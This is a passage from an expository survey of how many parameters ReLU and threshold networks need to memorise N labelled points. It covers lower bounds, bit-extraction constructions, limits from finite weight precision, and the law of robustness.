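In the earlier paper on interpolation, Sontag also defined a measure between these two requirements. It is the largest N for which the sets of N points that can be shattered are dense, meaning that an arbitrarily small shift can turn any set of N points into one that can be shattered. For straight lines in the plane this number is three, because a slight movement of one of three points in a row can form a triangle, which lines can shatter. Like the assumption of general position, this measure leaves out exceptional arrangements.

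Even so, Sontag's 1997 theorem on points in general position prevents the number of points from being much larger than the number of parameters. Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, states the consequence for ReLU networks: if a network can fit binary labels on a dense collection of data sets, then

P ≥ (N − 1)/2.

For a million points on a line and a width of 100, this means the network needs at least 51 hidden layers. Counting sign patterns, also for binary labels, gave a minimum of only four. At depths from four to 50, a network of this width might shatter some set of a million points, but it cannot shatter every such set.

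This theorem does not identify how close together the points must be before the difficulty arises. For any δ > 0, the δ-separated data sets are not dense, because a small shift cannot separate two points that coincide by as much as δ. The theorem therefore does not apply to them. Siegel fills this gap by proving that a ReLU network which shatters every δ-separated set of N points in the unit ball has at least N/6 parameters if

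δ < e^(−cN)

for a certain constant c. For a million points and one input, N/6 parameters at width 100 require 18 hidden layers.

The proof uses an evenly spaced grid of T points on a line, where T = 1/δ is much larger than N, and pairs up neighbouring points. For any choice of N/2 pairs, the network must be able to fit the N labels that make the left point of each chosen pair positive and the right point negative.

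A single sign pattern on the whole grid can fit several choices, but only if it changes sign often. For example, a grid of eight points has four pairs, and with N = 4 there are six ways to choose two of them. The pattern + − + − + − + −, which has seven sign changes, fits all six. A pattern with only three sign changes can have the signs + − on at most two pairs, so it fits at most one choice, and the network would need at least six such patterns.

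In general, suppose the network's output can change sign at most M times. One pattern then fits at most as many choices as there are ways to pick N/2 pairs out of M, and Siegel deduces that the network must produce at least

(T/4M)^(N/2)

patterns on the grid. Warren's lemma supplies an upper limit. Siegel applies it once, listing the polynomials for all combinations of active and inactive neurons, and finds that the logarithm of the number of patterns is at most P log T plus P times a term of order P. Combining the two limits gives

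(N/2)(log T − log 4M) ≤ P(log T + a term of order P).

Assume that P is less than N/6. For ReLU networks, log 4M is also at most of order P, because the number of pieces is at most exponential in the size of the network. So if T is exponentially large in N, log T is at least twice as large as each of the other terms. The left side is then at least (N/4) log T, and the right side is at most (3P/2) log T. Hence P ≥ N/6, which contradicts the assumption.

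Roughly speaking, locating N/2 label changes on a grid of T points takes (N/2) log T units of information, and each parameter can supply log T. Smaller gaps between points increase both amounts by the same factor, so the number of parameters has to grow with N. Each binary label carries only one bit, but the network also needs information about the positions of the points, which the VC dimension does not account for.

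With c = 1 and a million points, the spacing δ in the theorem would have to be below about 10^(−434,294). Ordinary data sets of this size cannot contain such small gaps, since the smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10^(−324). The theorem shows that a network can have far fewer parameters than points only under some assumption about spacing, but the assumption can be weak.

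### How spacing and the number of labels enter the bound

Between ordinary spacings and exponentially small ones, the lower bound should depend on δ. Yang and Yang give such a bound, which also includes the number of possible labels C. They assume that networks of width W and depth L can fit every δ-separated set of N points in the unit ball exactly, with any labels from 1 to C. Then both of the following hold:

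W²L ≳ min{N, log(1/δ) + √(N log C)}

W²L² ≳ max{N log C/(log N + log C), min{N, log²(1/δ)}}

The log C term in the second line comes from counting the Cᴺ possible labellings of N fixed points. The layer-by-layer argument limits how many of these a network can produce. For binary labels, the requirement is again W²L² ≳ N/log N. If C grows as a power of N, the logarithms cancel and the requirement becomes W²L² ≳ N.

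The terms with δ come from a refinement of the grid argument. Let K be the number of patterns that the network can produce on a grid of spacing δ, where a pattern now records which label each output is closest to. Choosing pairs of neighbouring points as before, Yang and Yang show that

log K ≳ N(log C + [log(1/δ) − L log(W + 1)]₊),

where [ ]₊ means that a negative value counts as zero. The subtracted term is the logarithm of (W + 1)ᴸ, the largest possible number of straight pieces. If the network can produce about as many pieces as the grid has points, one pattern can fit a great many choices of pairs, and the positions of the points no longer add to the count. The layer-by-layer use of Warren's lemma gives the upper limit

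log K ≲ W²L² log(1/δ) + W²L log C.

If log(1/δ) is at least 2L log(W + 1), the bracket is at least half of log(1/δ), and comparing the two limits gives W²L² ≳ N. If log(1/δ) is smaller than that, the network is large enough to have roughly 1/δ pieces. In this case log(1/δ) is also smaller than 2WL, and squaring gives W²L² > log²(1/δ)/4. Together, the two cases give W²L² ≳ min{N, log²(1/δ)}.

The bound on W²L comes from the version of the argument that applies Warren's lemma only once. It gives

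log K ≲ W²L(log(1/δ) + WL + log C).

Here log(1/δ) is multiplied by W²L instead of W²L². When the points are extremely close together, log(1/δ) is much larger than WL, and this limit is the stricter one. Extra depth then helps only by adding parameters, as with real labels. Once log(1/δ) reaches the order of N, the bound becomes W²L ≳ N, which agrees with Siegel's theorem.

The next table applies this to binary labels on a million points at width 100. The right-hand column gives the order of depth at which networks are known to succeed, either by packing labels into the digits of weights or by using about one parameter per point. All figures leave out constants.

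| Spacing δ | log(1/δ) | Layers required | Layers known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 14 | 2 | 18 |
| e^(−1,000) | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| e^(−100,000) | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
| e^(−500,000) | 500,000 | 50 | 100 |
| e^(−1,000,000) | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

Including the constants changes these figures substantially. The constants in Siegel's theorem reduce the last lower bound from 100 layers to 18, and those in Yang and Yang's constructions increase the right-hand column more than tenfold. In the top row, the exact counts for binary labels also raise the minimum from two to four. The table is therefore a guide to how the requirement changes with spacing, not to the size of network one would build.

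The upper and lower bounds have the same order in some cases. For extremely small spacings, with log(1/δ) at least of order N, the optimal order is W²L = Θ(N). For ordinary spacings, where 1/δ grows as a power of N, the comparison depends on the number of labels and on the width. The best construction that Yang and Yang give for a fixed input dimension satisfies

W²L² log W ≲ N(log(1/δ) + log C).

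If C and the width both grow as powers of N, this matches the lower bound W²L² ≳ N. With a fixed number of labels, the bounds on W²L² differ by a factor of log N. At constant width, the construction needs a depth of order √(N log N), while the O(PU) bound on the VC dimension gives a minimum depth of order √N. These depths differ by a factor of √(log N), which is about 3.7 for a million points.

At intermediate spacings, the lower bounds and the construction can differ by more than a logarithmic factor. For networks of constant width with binary labels, when log(1/δ) is of order √N, both lower bounds require a depth of order √N, while the construction has a depth of order N^(3/4). For a million points, ignoring constant factors, these are 1,000 and about 32,000 layers. The ratio between them, of order N^(1/4), is the largest at constant width. It shrinks as the points move further apart, because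 the construction needs fewer layers, and as they move closer together, because the lower bound rises. No known result shows whether narrow networks at these spacings need the additional depth.

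## How can a deep network hold more labels than it has parameters?

A single weight can store many binary labels, one in each of its binary digits. A network can therefore fit more labels than it has parameters if its layers can extract the right digit for each input. This extraction takes depth because each layer handles only a few digits. However, depth alone does not reduce the number of parameters needed, as the narrowest networks show.

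### Two neurons per layer

A ReLU network with one neuron per layer cannot memorise even three points. The first neuron computes σ(w·x + b), and each later neuron computes σ(at + b), where t is the previous neuron's output. Each of these functions either never falls or never rises along a straight line, and so does the network's output. It therefore cannot equal 0, 1 and 0 at three successive points on the line.

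Two neurons per layer are enough. Hernández and Zuazua (2024), in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that a network of width 2 with 2N + 4C − 1 layers can fit any N distinct points with C possible labels. Their method merges points that have the same label. Take the points 1, 2 and 3 with the labels 0, 1 and 0. The first layer computes

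p = σ(x − 5/2) and q = σ(3/2 − x),

which sends the three points to (0, 1/2), (0, 0) and (1/2, 0). The outer points now lie on different axes. The second layer computes σ(p + q − 3/4) and σ(1/4 − p − q). Both are zero at the outer points, which therefore merge, while the second is 1/4 at the middle point. Multiplying it by four gives the labels. In larger data sets, the other neuron keeps the points further out from merging too.

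For N points in C classes, the first layer projects the inputs to a line. Merging then takes two layers per point, and another 4C − 2 layers put the merged points in order and move them to the values of their labels. For a million points in ten dimensions with binary labels, the network has 2,000,007 layers and 8,000,040 parameters, or about eight parameters per point. The network's size grows in proportion to N because it processes the points one by one. But this construction works however close together the points are, and any construction that does so needs at least about N/2 parameters.

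### Labels as digits

A deep network can hold more labels than it has parameters by using bit extraction, which Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir introduced in 1998 to prove lower bounds on the VC dimension. Every version of the technique combines a way to encode a string of bits as a number with a network that decodes the number, as *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) points out.

The labels 1, 0, 1, 1 can be written as the binary fraction 0.1011, which is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875. Doubling a binary fraction moves its first digit in front of the point, so that digit is 1 if the doubled number is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the digit leaves a fraction that contains the remaining labels. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) uses this version of the method.

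| Step | Fraction t | Doubled | Digit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6875 | 1.375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling and subtracting are linear, so a ReLU layer can do both exactly. The threshold is harder, because it jumps from 0 to 1 and a ReLU network's output cannot jump. But the fractions in this example are all multiples of 1/16, so none lies strictly between 7/16 and 1/2. The function

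16σ(t − 7/16) − 16σ(t − 1/2)

is 0 up to 7/16, rises to 1 at 1/2 and stays there. It gives the right digit for every four-digit fraction. A third neuron, σ(t), carries t forward, and the next layer receives 2t minus the digit. Each digit thus takes one layer of three neurons, plus whatever the network needs to keep the digits it has already extracted.

For binary fractions with n digits, the rise has to fit into a gap of 2⁻ⁿ, so its slope is 2ⁿ. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* encodes the bits in base three instead, so that the string 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1/3 + 1/27 + 1/81. Such a number is below 1/6 if its first digit is 0 and at least 1/3 if it is 1. A slope of 6 is then enough for strings of any length, although the stored number still needs more digits as the string grows.

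### One decoder for many numbers

A deep network can save parameters by storing labels in several numbers and using the same decoder for all of them, since the decoder's weights do not depend on the labels. Storing n labels in a single number saves nothing, because the decoder needs about n layers and each layer has its own parameters.

Suppose a network stores m numbers with n digits each, where each digit is a label. Selecting a number takes a few parameters per number, and extracting a digit takes a few parameters per digit position. The network therefore stores mn labels with on the order of m + n parameters. For a million labels, it can store 1,000 numbers of 1,000 digits, so m + n is 2,000. For a given product mn, the sum m + n is smallest when m and n are equal, so storing N labels this way takes on the order of √N parameters.

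Bartlett and colleagues use inputs made of two parts, one indicating which number to select and the other which digit to output. The network can shatter the set of all mn such inputs. *Neural Network Approximation* gives a constant-width version, in which networks with 11 neurons per layer and 15n + 2 layers can shatter a set of at least cn² points, for some constant c. Doubling the depth doubles the number of parameters but quadruples the number of labels.

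Wider layers can extract several digits at once. In Bartlett and colleagues' construction, a block of five layers with about 5 × 2ʳ neurons extracts r digits. The number of neurons grows exponentially with r, so this saves only a logarithmic factor, but that factor brings their lower bound on the VC dimension up to the upper bound.

These networks work for favourable inputs, which already indicate where their labels are stored. With arbitrary inputs, the network also has to use each point's position to compute which number and which digit hold its label.

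### A label for every slot

Park and colleagues were the first to do this with fewer parameters than points. They project the inputs onto a line and scale them so that each lands in a different slot, an interval between consecutive whole numbers. The network could then store one label for every slot, including the empty ones, and use the slot's number to find the label. By the argument above, a table of V slots needs about √V parameters. But after the projection, V can be of order N²√d times the ratio of the largest distance between inputs to the smallest, which makes √V larger than N.

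The network therefore shrinks the range first. To halve it to T slots, a layer leaves the points in the lower half in place and shifts those in the upper half down, all by the same amount, wrapping around at the end. A bad shift would put two points in the same slot. Each pair of one lower and one upper point rules out at most one shift, and there are at most (N/2)² such pairs, so if T is larger than N²/4, some shift avoids every collision. A layer of three neurons is enough for each halving down to this size.

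Below N²/4 slots, a single shift may not be enough, and each further halving takes twice as many neurons as the one before. Reducing the range to V slots costs about N²/V parameters in all. The best compromise between shrinking the range and storing the table is therefore

N²/V = √V, or V = N^(4/3),

and both parts then cost about N^(2/3) parameters. For a million points, this means 100 million slots, of which one in a hundred contains a point, and roughly 10,000 parameters before constants.

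With the constants included, Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough for ImageNet and 4.5 million for the 15.8 million labelled objects in Open Images. They also show that three neurons per layer are enough to memorise N points, with a depth of order N^(2/3) for a fixed number of labels and ordinary spacings. Finally, they derive conditions under which a given architecture can memorise N points. These conditions favour networks whose last layers are deep and narrow, because those layers extract the labels.

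### Storing the inputs with the labels

Nearly all the slots in that table are empty. Vardi and colleagues avoid storing labels for the empty slots by encoding each input in the weights next to its label. Their network has three stages.

**Projection.** The first stage also maps the inputs to a line. Some direction shrinks no distance between two inputs by more than a factor of order N²√d. For a random direction, the chance that a given pair shrinks by more than this is less than 2/N², and there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so some direction works for all of them. After scaling, the projected points are at least 2 apart and lie between 0 and

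R = 10N²√(πd)/δ

for inputs in the unit ball. Their whole-number parts are all different, so each input now has its own identifying number with about log₂R binary digits. For a million points in ten dimensions with δ = 0.001, that is 56 digits.

**Selecting a block.** The projected points, in increasing order, form m blocks of n neighbours. Each block has two integers. One, u, consists of the identifying numbers of its n points written one after another, and the other, w, consists of their labels in the same order. The second stage has to output the u and w of the block that contains the input. For a block that runs from a to b, it computes

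σ(1 − σ(2a − 2x)) + σ(1 − σ(2x − 2b)) − 1,

which is 1 between a and b and 0 at any point more than 1/2 outside. Because the points are at least 2 apart, a and b can be whole numbers such that this test is 1 for every point of the block and 0 for every other data point. The network multiplies the result by the block's integers and adds it to a running total. Only one block contributes, so the total ends up as the right u and w. This takes about three layers per block.

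The third stage finds the label of x by going through the n points of the selected block. For each point, it extracts an identifying number y from u and a label from w, then uses the same kind of test to check whether x lies between y and y + 1. If the test gives 1, the network adds the label to the output. If it gives 0, a large negative bias sets the output of the neuron carrying the label to zero. Exactly one point in the block matches, so the final output is that point's label.

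Vardi and colleagues extract the digits with Telgarsky's mirror map. Applying the map i times gives a zigzag of 2ⁱ pieces that alternately rise and fall. The i-th digit of a number is 1 if the number lies on a falling piece and 0 if it lies on a rising one. The network can tell which kind of piece it is by applying the map to two slightly different numbers and comparing the results. For the labels 1, 0, 1, 1, the two numbers are 0.6875 + 1/64 and 0.6875 + 1/32.

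| Times applied | Result for the smaller number | Result for the larger number | Piece | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59375 | 0.5625 | falling | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8125 | 0.875 | rising | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 | falling | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | falling | 1 |

A ReLU neuron applied to the suitably scaled difference between the two results outputs the digit. The network can output irregular labels even though the zigzag is regular, because it applies the zigzag to a stored number whose digits hold those labels.

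The best block size minimises the total depth. Selecting one of m blocks takes about 3m layers. If identifying numbers have ρ digits and labels have no more than that, extraction from a block of n points takes about (3ρ + 2)n layers. Since mn = N, fewer blocks make selection shorter but extraction longer, and the total is smallest when both stages are equally deep. Without the factor ρ, this would give about √N blocks of about √N points. Because of that factor, the blocks should be somewhat smaller and more numerous, so Vardi and colleagues choose √(N log N) blocks of √(N/log N) points.

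In the example with 56 digits, dividing the points into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 would require about 173,000 layers, while dividing them into about 7,500 blocks of 133 would require only 45,000.

The network has width 12. If 1/δ and the number of labels grow no faster than a power of N, its depth and its number of parameters are both of order √(N log N), not counting one parameter for each input coordinate. This is within a factor of √(log N) of the minimum for constant width. Vardi and colleagues conclude that fitting every separated set of N points takes hardly more parameters than shattering one favourable set.

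The constants are large, however. The example with 45,000 layers has about seven million parameters when written as a fully connected network of width 12, though most of them are zero. Yun and colleagues' network with two hidden layers needs only about four million. For ten billion points with the same spacing, the deep network has about 5.5 million layers and 860 million parameters, or less than one parameter for every ten points.

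### Exchanging depth for width

Vardi and colleagues also give a version for networks of limited depth. For any L up to √N, they divide the data into N/L² subsets of L² points. A narrow network with a depth of about L, up to logarithmic factors, can memorise each subset. These networks run in parallel, and each outputs zero for points outside its own subset, so summing their outputs gives the right label. The whole network is about N/L² wide and has about N/L non-zero weights, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

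This count depends on the narrow networks not being connected to each other. A fully connected network of the same width and depth has on the order of W²L = N²/L³ parameters, which is below N only if L is larger than N^(1/3). For a million points and a depth of 100, the width is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The narrow networks then have about 10,000 non-zero weights in total, while the fully connected network has a million parameters.

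Yang and Yang make better use of the connections. Their networks satisfy the bound given earlier for inputs of fixed dimension:

W²L² log W ≲ N(log(1/δ) + log C).

A network of depth L then needs a width of only √N/L, up to logarithmic factors. In the example with a million points and a depth of 100, the width is 10 instead of 100, and even the fully connected network has only about 10,000 parameters.

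The three stages are the same as before, but three settings control the shape of the network:

- S is the number of points in a block. Larger blocks mean fewer of them to select from, but more points to check in the last stage.
- γ is the number of points that the last stage checks at once. It goes through a block in S/γ groups.
- T is the number of layers in which it extracts the digits for one group. A smaller T makes the network shallower, but each layer then has to extract more digits and must be wider.

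If T is about the number of digits in one identifying number, each layer extracts about one digit for each of the γ points in a group. Extracting γ digits in a single layer takes about 2^γ neurons, so W is of order 2^γ. The last stage is about ST/γ layers deep.

Wide layers also help with selecting the block. Instead of testing the blocks one after another, Yang and Yang use a piecewise linear function that is constant on each block and has the value of the block's integer there. A network of width W and depth L can produce about W²L bends, so it can handle about that many blocks. There are N/S blocks, so the two stages are in balance when

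N/S ≈ W²L, with L ≈ ST/γ.

Eliminating S gives W²L²γ ≈ NT. Substituting γ ≈ log W and T ≈ log(1/δ) + log C gives the bound above.

The formulas in their theorem give the following sizes for a million points in ten dimensions, with δ = 0.001, binary labels and T = 56.

| Points checked at once (γ) | Points per block (S) | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | 22 | 23,188 |
| 2 | 62 | 50 | 5,488 |
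| 3 | 33 | 94 | 1,948 |
| 4 | 20 | 173 | 886 |

Going from one point at a time to four makes the network about 26 times shallower and eight times wider. The parameter count grows with the square of the width, so it rises from about 12 million to 27 million despite the smaller depth. The deepest network therefore has the fewest parameters, although at this N all four networks have more parameters than there are points.

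Adapting the block size also reduces the depth needed when the points are very close together. Vardi and colleagues always put about √(N/log N) points in a block. Yang and Yang use about √(N/T) at constant width, so their blocks shrink as the identifying numbers get longer. For a million points with δ = e^(−1,000), an identifying number has about 1,500 digits, and the smaller blocks cut the depth from about 330,000 layers to about 39,000, ignoring constants.

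### What the saving requires

Bit extraction needs neurons that can pass on a fraction, but threshold neurons output only 0 or 1, so the remainder after the first digit would be lost. Depth can still reduce the number of neurons a threshold network needs, but it cannot bring the number of weights much below N. Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues show in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (2021) that about 1/δ + √N neurons and d/δ + N weights are enough, up to logarithmic factors. In Vershynin's earlier theorem, the number of neurons grew like e^(1/δ²), which is about 10⁴³ for δ = 0.1.

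Each neuron in the first layer of this construction outputs 0 or 1 depending on which side of a random hyperplane through the origin the input lies. If the angle between two inputs is at least δ, a random hyperplane separates them with probability at least δ/2π. With enough neurons, every pair is separated by at least one hyperplane, so each input has its own string of zeros and ones. For a million points and a minimum angle of 0.1 radians, about 1,700 neurons are enough.

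The next layers shorten these strings to a length of order log N. Further layers then expand them so that groups of about √N points have linearly independent strings. As in Huang's network, a separate neuron then fits the labels of each group. Each of these roughly √N neurons has at least one incoming weight for every point in its group, so the total number of weights is still at least of order N. The network has only on the order of log((log N)/δ) layers, far fewer than the ReLU constructions.

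The 1/δ term comes from the first layer, and some growth as δ shrinks is unavoidable for threshold networks. Rajput and colleagues prove that for some δ-separated data sets, any threshold network needs at least on the order of 1/√δ neurons in its first layer, up to a logarithmic factor. In a ReLU network, the first layer can be a single neuron that passes on the whole projected value, so the spacing matters only because it sets the number of digits.

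For ReLU networks, the saving in parameters depends on two assumptions about the data, one of which is that the inputs are at least some distance δ apart. Halving δ adds one binary digit to each identifying number, so moderately close points need few extra parameters. But if δ is about e^(−N), each identifying number has more than N digits, and extracting even one of them takes about as many parameters as there are points. In that case, Yang and Yang fit the labels directly with a piecewise linear function, with W²L of order N.

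If the inputs are evenly spaced, however, the network does not have to store them, because a point's position already indicates where its label is. Yang and Yang cite a construction for this case with W²L² of order N log C, which does not depend on δ. The difference between the two bounds comes from having to identify irregularly placed points. In the example with δ = 0.001, each point's identifying number takes 56 digits, while its label takes only two.

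The other assumption is that there are finitely many labels. Vardi and colleagues extract the binary digits of the identifying number and of the label in parallel, so labels of up to 56 digits, which allow about 7 × 10¹⁶ different labels, would add no layers in this example. Specifying a real label to within one part in a million takes only 20 digits. But an exact real label can have infinitely many digits, and no finite number of layers can extract them all. This agrees with the lower bound of one parameter per point for real labels.

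Both constructions also assume that a weight can have as many digits as necessary. With 133 points in a block and 56 binary digits per point, the integer u has 7,448 digits, whereas a standard double-precision number stores 53.

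## Do the savings from depth survive limited precision and a demand for smoothness?

If every weight has the same fixed number of digits, the number of weights must grow in proportion to N, however deep the network is. If the output must also change slowly as the input changes, the number of weights needed can rise to about N times the input dimension d.

### Counting bits

Suppose an architecture has P parameters of b bits each. A parameter then has at most 2ᵇ possible values, so the whole architecture has at most 2^(Pb) settings. Each setting produces one labelling of N fixed points, and memorisation requires all Cᴺ of them. Therefore

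Pb ≥ N log₂ C.

This argument holds for any depth, activation function and positions of the points. It also covers floating-point numbers, because a 16-bit format has at most 2¹⁶ values however they are spaced. Memorising a million arbitrary binary labels takes a million bits in total, so a network needs at least 62,500 weights at 16 bits each, or 31,250 at 32 bits. A network with 1,000 weights (√N) needs at least 1,000 bits per weight.

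For labels with k binary digits, the requirement becomes Pb ≥ Nk. If the labels have as many digits as the weights, the network needs at least one weight per point, as it does for exact real labels.

### Exchanging weights for bits

Vardi and colleagues prove a version of this bound for networks that may also differ in which neurons they connect. One can describe such a network by listing, for each non-zero weight, its value and the two neurons it joins. This takes about b + 2 log₂ P bits per weight, so the VC dimension is O(Pb + P log P). A network with N^(1−ε) parameters, where ε is between 0 and 1/2, therefore needs N^ε bits per weight, up to logarithmic factors.

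Their second theorem shows that this many bits are also enough for separated points, again up to logarithmic factors. The proof divides the data into subsets, as in the version for limited depth, but places the narrow networks one after another instead of side by side and keeps a running total of their outputs. There are N/B² subsets of B² points, where B can be anything up to √N, and each network has a depth of about B and weights of about B bits. The width stays constant and the total depth is about

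(N/B²) × B = N/B,

so the whole network has about N/B parameters of about B bits each.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network can memorise a million points with a million weights of one bit, 32,000 weights of 32 bits, or 1,000 weights of 1,000 bits. Each option takes about a million bits in total, so depth reduces the number of weights but not the memory they occupy. For N points, using more than about √N bits per weight doesn't reduce the number of weights further, because a network needs on the order of √N parameters even with unlimited precision.

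Depth can also replace precision. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* shows how to convert a network with high-precision weights into a deeper one that computes the same function with low-precision weights. For the approximation problem in that paper, the total memory stays close to the minimum. A simple case is multiplying a positive number t by the binary fraction 0.1011. Starting from the last digit, each layer adds t if the digit is 1 and then halves the result:

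t/2 = 0.1t
(t/2 + t)/2 = 0.11t
0.11t/2 = 0.011t
(0.011t + t)/2 = 0.1011t

Four layers with weights of 0, 1/2 or 1 have replaced one four-digit weight, but the numbers passed between the layers still have all their digits. Hardware rounds these numbers too, whereas the theorems above restrict only the weights.

### Ordinary number formats

In practice the hardware fixes the precision, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a trend towards fewer bits. Researchers have trained large language models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Each such weight can store at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so memorising a million arbitrary binary labels requires at least 630,930 weights.

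At any fixed precision, then, depth cannot bring the number of parameters below a constant multiple of N, though it could reduce the constant. Yun and colleagues constructed a network with two hidden layers and about four parameters per point, although their proof does not limit the precision of the weights. For binary labels and 16-bit weights, no deeper network can reduce that count by more than a factor of 64. With unlimited precision, the possible saving grows roughly like √N.

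### The price of a smooth fit

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| divided by the distance between x and x′, over all pairs of distinct inputs. It measures how steep f is at its steepest. The zigzag through the four points at the start has a Lipschitz constant of 4. No function that fits those points can have a smaller constant, because neighbouring labels differ by 1 over a distance of 1/4.

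Bit extraction produces extremely steep functions. In the example with a million points in ten dimensions and δ = 0.001, the first neuron stretches distances along its direction by a factor of 2N²√(πd)/δ, or about 10¹⁶. Shifting an input by little more than 10⁻¹⁶ can therefore change the output from the correct label to zero, even though every other data point is at least 0.001 away.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that smooth fits generally need many more parameters. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version of their theorem with explicit constants. Up to logarithmic factors, any network with P parameters that fits N noisy labels has, with high probability, a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

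√(Nd/P).

Keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as N and d grow therefore takes about Nd parameters.

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the inputs must be random draws from a distribution on which smooth functions are nearly constant, a property called isoperimetry. For d-dimensional inputs of length about one, a function with Lipschitz constant K must differ from its average by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cK²)), for some constant c. Uniform points on a sphere and suitably scaled Gaussian points both satisfy this. Second, the labels must contain noise (coin-toss labels are entirely noise), and the network must fit them with a mean squared error clearly below the noise variance. Third, the weights must be no larger than some power of the size of the problem.

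The proof is another counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin tosses with values 1 and −1, and fix a function with Lipschitz constant K before drawing the data. At random inputs, its values typically differ from their average by about K/√d. The sum of these differences, each multiplied by its label, is typically of order K√(N/d), whereas a fit requires a sum of order N. The probability of reaching that by chance is at most about exp(−Nd/K²), up to a constant in the exponent. With bounded weights, P parameters can produce only about exp(P × a logarithmic factor) noticeably different functions. One of these can be expected to fit only if P is at least of order Nd/K², up to the logarithm. A fixed function with no limit on its slope would match N coin tosses with probability 2⁻ᴺ. For K of order one, requiring smoothness therefore multiplies both the exponent and the number of parameters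 needed by about d.

Limited precision makes the argument simpler. If the weights have b bits each, there are at most 2^(Pb) functions to consider, so

Pb ≳ Nd/K²,

with no logarithm and no separate assumption about the size of the weights. At a fixed precision, a smooth fit to such data therefore needs on the order of Nd parameters at any depth.

With unlimited precision, the law allows depth to save more parameters. A small change to an early weight can grow from layer to layer, so the logarithmic factor can be of order L, and the guarantee then weakens to roughly PL ≳ Nd. The law in its usual form also assumes weights of limited size, so it does not cover Vardi and colleagues' network, whose integers have thousands of digits.

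Whether this assumption is needed depends on depth. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons obey the law however large their weights are. Their Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(N/m), up to a logarithm. This agrees with the general formula, since such a network has about md parameters. Each neuron bends the output along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. If the network has Lipschitz constant K, its slope can change by at most 2K at a bend, which limits how much each neuron can contribute. This argument fails with two hidden layers, and Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks of that depth with unbounded weights that violate the law.

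With one hidden layer, a smooth fit requires more neurons. The slab construction fits N points in general position with about 4N/d neurons, but its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order √d, up to a logarithmic factor. Keeping the constant bounded takes about N neurons, and Shmalo shows that 2N are enough for well-separated points in high dimensions.

The factor d also depends on the distribution of the inputs. Peter weakens isoperimetry to a condition that allows more frequent large deviations. The same bound then holds only while P times the logarithmic factor is at most 61N. Beyond that, a weaker bound applies, and a bounded Lipschitz constant requires only about N√d parameters. Peter also gives an example in which this weaker bound has the right order. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution on a bounded region and obtain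 a lower bound of order √(N/P) on the Lipschitz constant, so keeping it bounded requires only about N parameters. They also show that the Lipschitz constant of any fit, by a network of any size, is at least of order N^(1/d). If N grows faster than exponentially in d, no number of parameters can make the fit smooth.

For classifiers, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) finds that low training error combined with stable predictions again takes on the order of Nd parameters.

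For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, Nd is about 154 million. With a million parameters, √(Nd/P) is about 12, but the constant in Peter's theorem is at most 1/512, which reduces the bound to at most about 0.02. Like many of the depth bounds, the law describes growth but gives no useful minimum at this size.

### Labels that hold in a ball around each point

Robust memorisation instead requires the network to output the correct label everywhere within a distance μ of each training point. The difficulty depends on the ratio ρ of μ to half the smallest distance between points with different labels. At ρ = 1 the balls of radius μ around two such points touch, so ρ must be below 1. The Bubeck–Sellke law does not apply directly, because the function may be as steep as necessary between the balls and the data may be any set of distinct points.

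Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, construct a network for every ρ below 1. They measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, so the balls are cubes. Let λ be the smallest distance between points with different labels. For each data point xᵢ, the network computes

Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ − yᵢSᵢ(x)/(λ − 2μ),

where Sᵢ(x) adds up how far each coordinate of x lies outside the cube around xᵢ. Inside that cube Sᵢ is zero, so Eᵢ equals the label. In the cube of any differently labelled point, some coordinate is at least λ − 2μ outside, so Eᵢ is zero or negative. The largest of all the Eᵢ and zero is therefore the correct label.

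The network handles the points one at a time, using two layers for each. It is 3d + 1 neurons wide and has (N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 non-zero parameters, or about 1.8 billion for the CIFAR-10 training set. If the zeros are counted too, as they are for a fully connected network, the total is of order Nd². As the cubes come close to touching, λ − 2μ approaches zero and the weights grow without limit. For binary labels, Yu and colleagues also give a version with moderate weights, the smallest Lipschitz constant that guarantees robustness, and on the order of Nd log d non-zero parameters.

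Smaller balls need fewer parameters. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, use ordinary Euclidean distance and count all parameters, including zeros. Apart from logarithms and the weights on the d inputs, the following numbers are enough:

| Range of ρ | Parameters |
|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| up to 1/(5√d) | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) |
| up to 1 | N d² ρ⁴ |

All three constructions first project the data to fewer dimensions. For the smallest balls, about log N dimensions are enough. The network divides this space into a grid and numbers the cells. If every ball fits inside a cell, and no cell contains balls with different labels, the cell's number can serve as the identifying number in Vardi and colleagues' construction.

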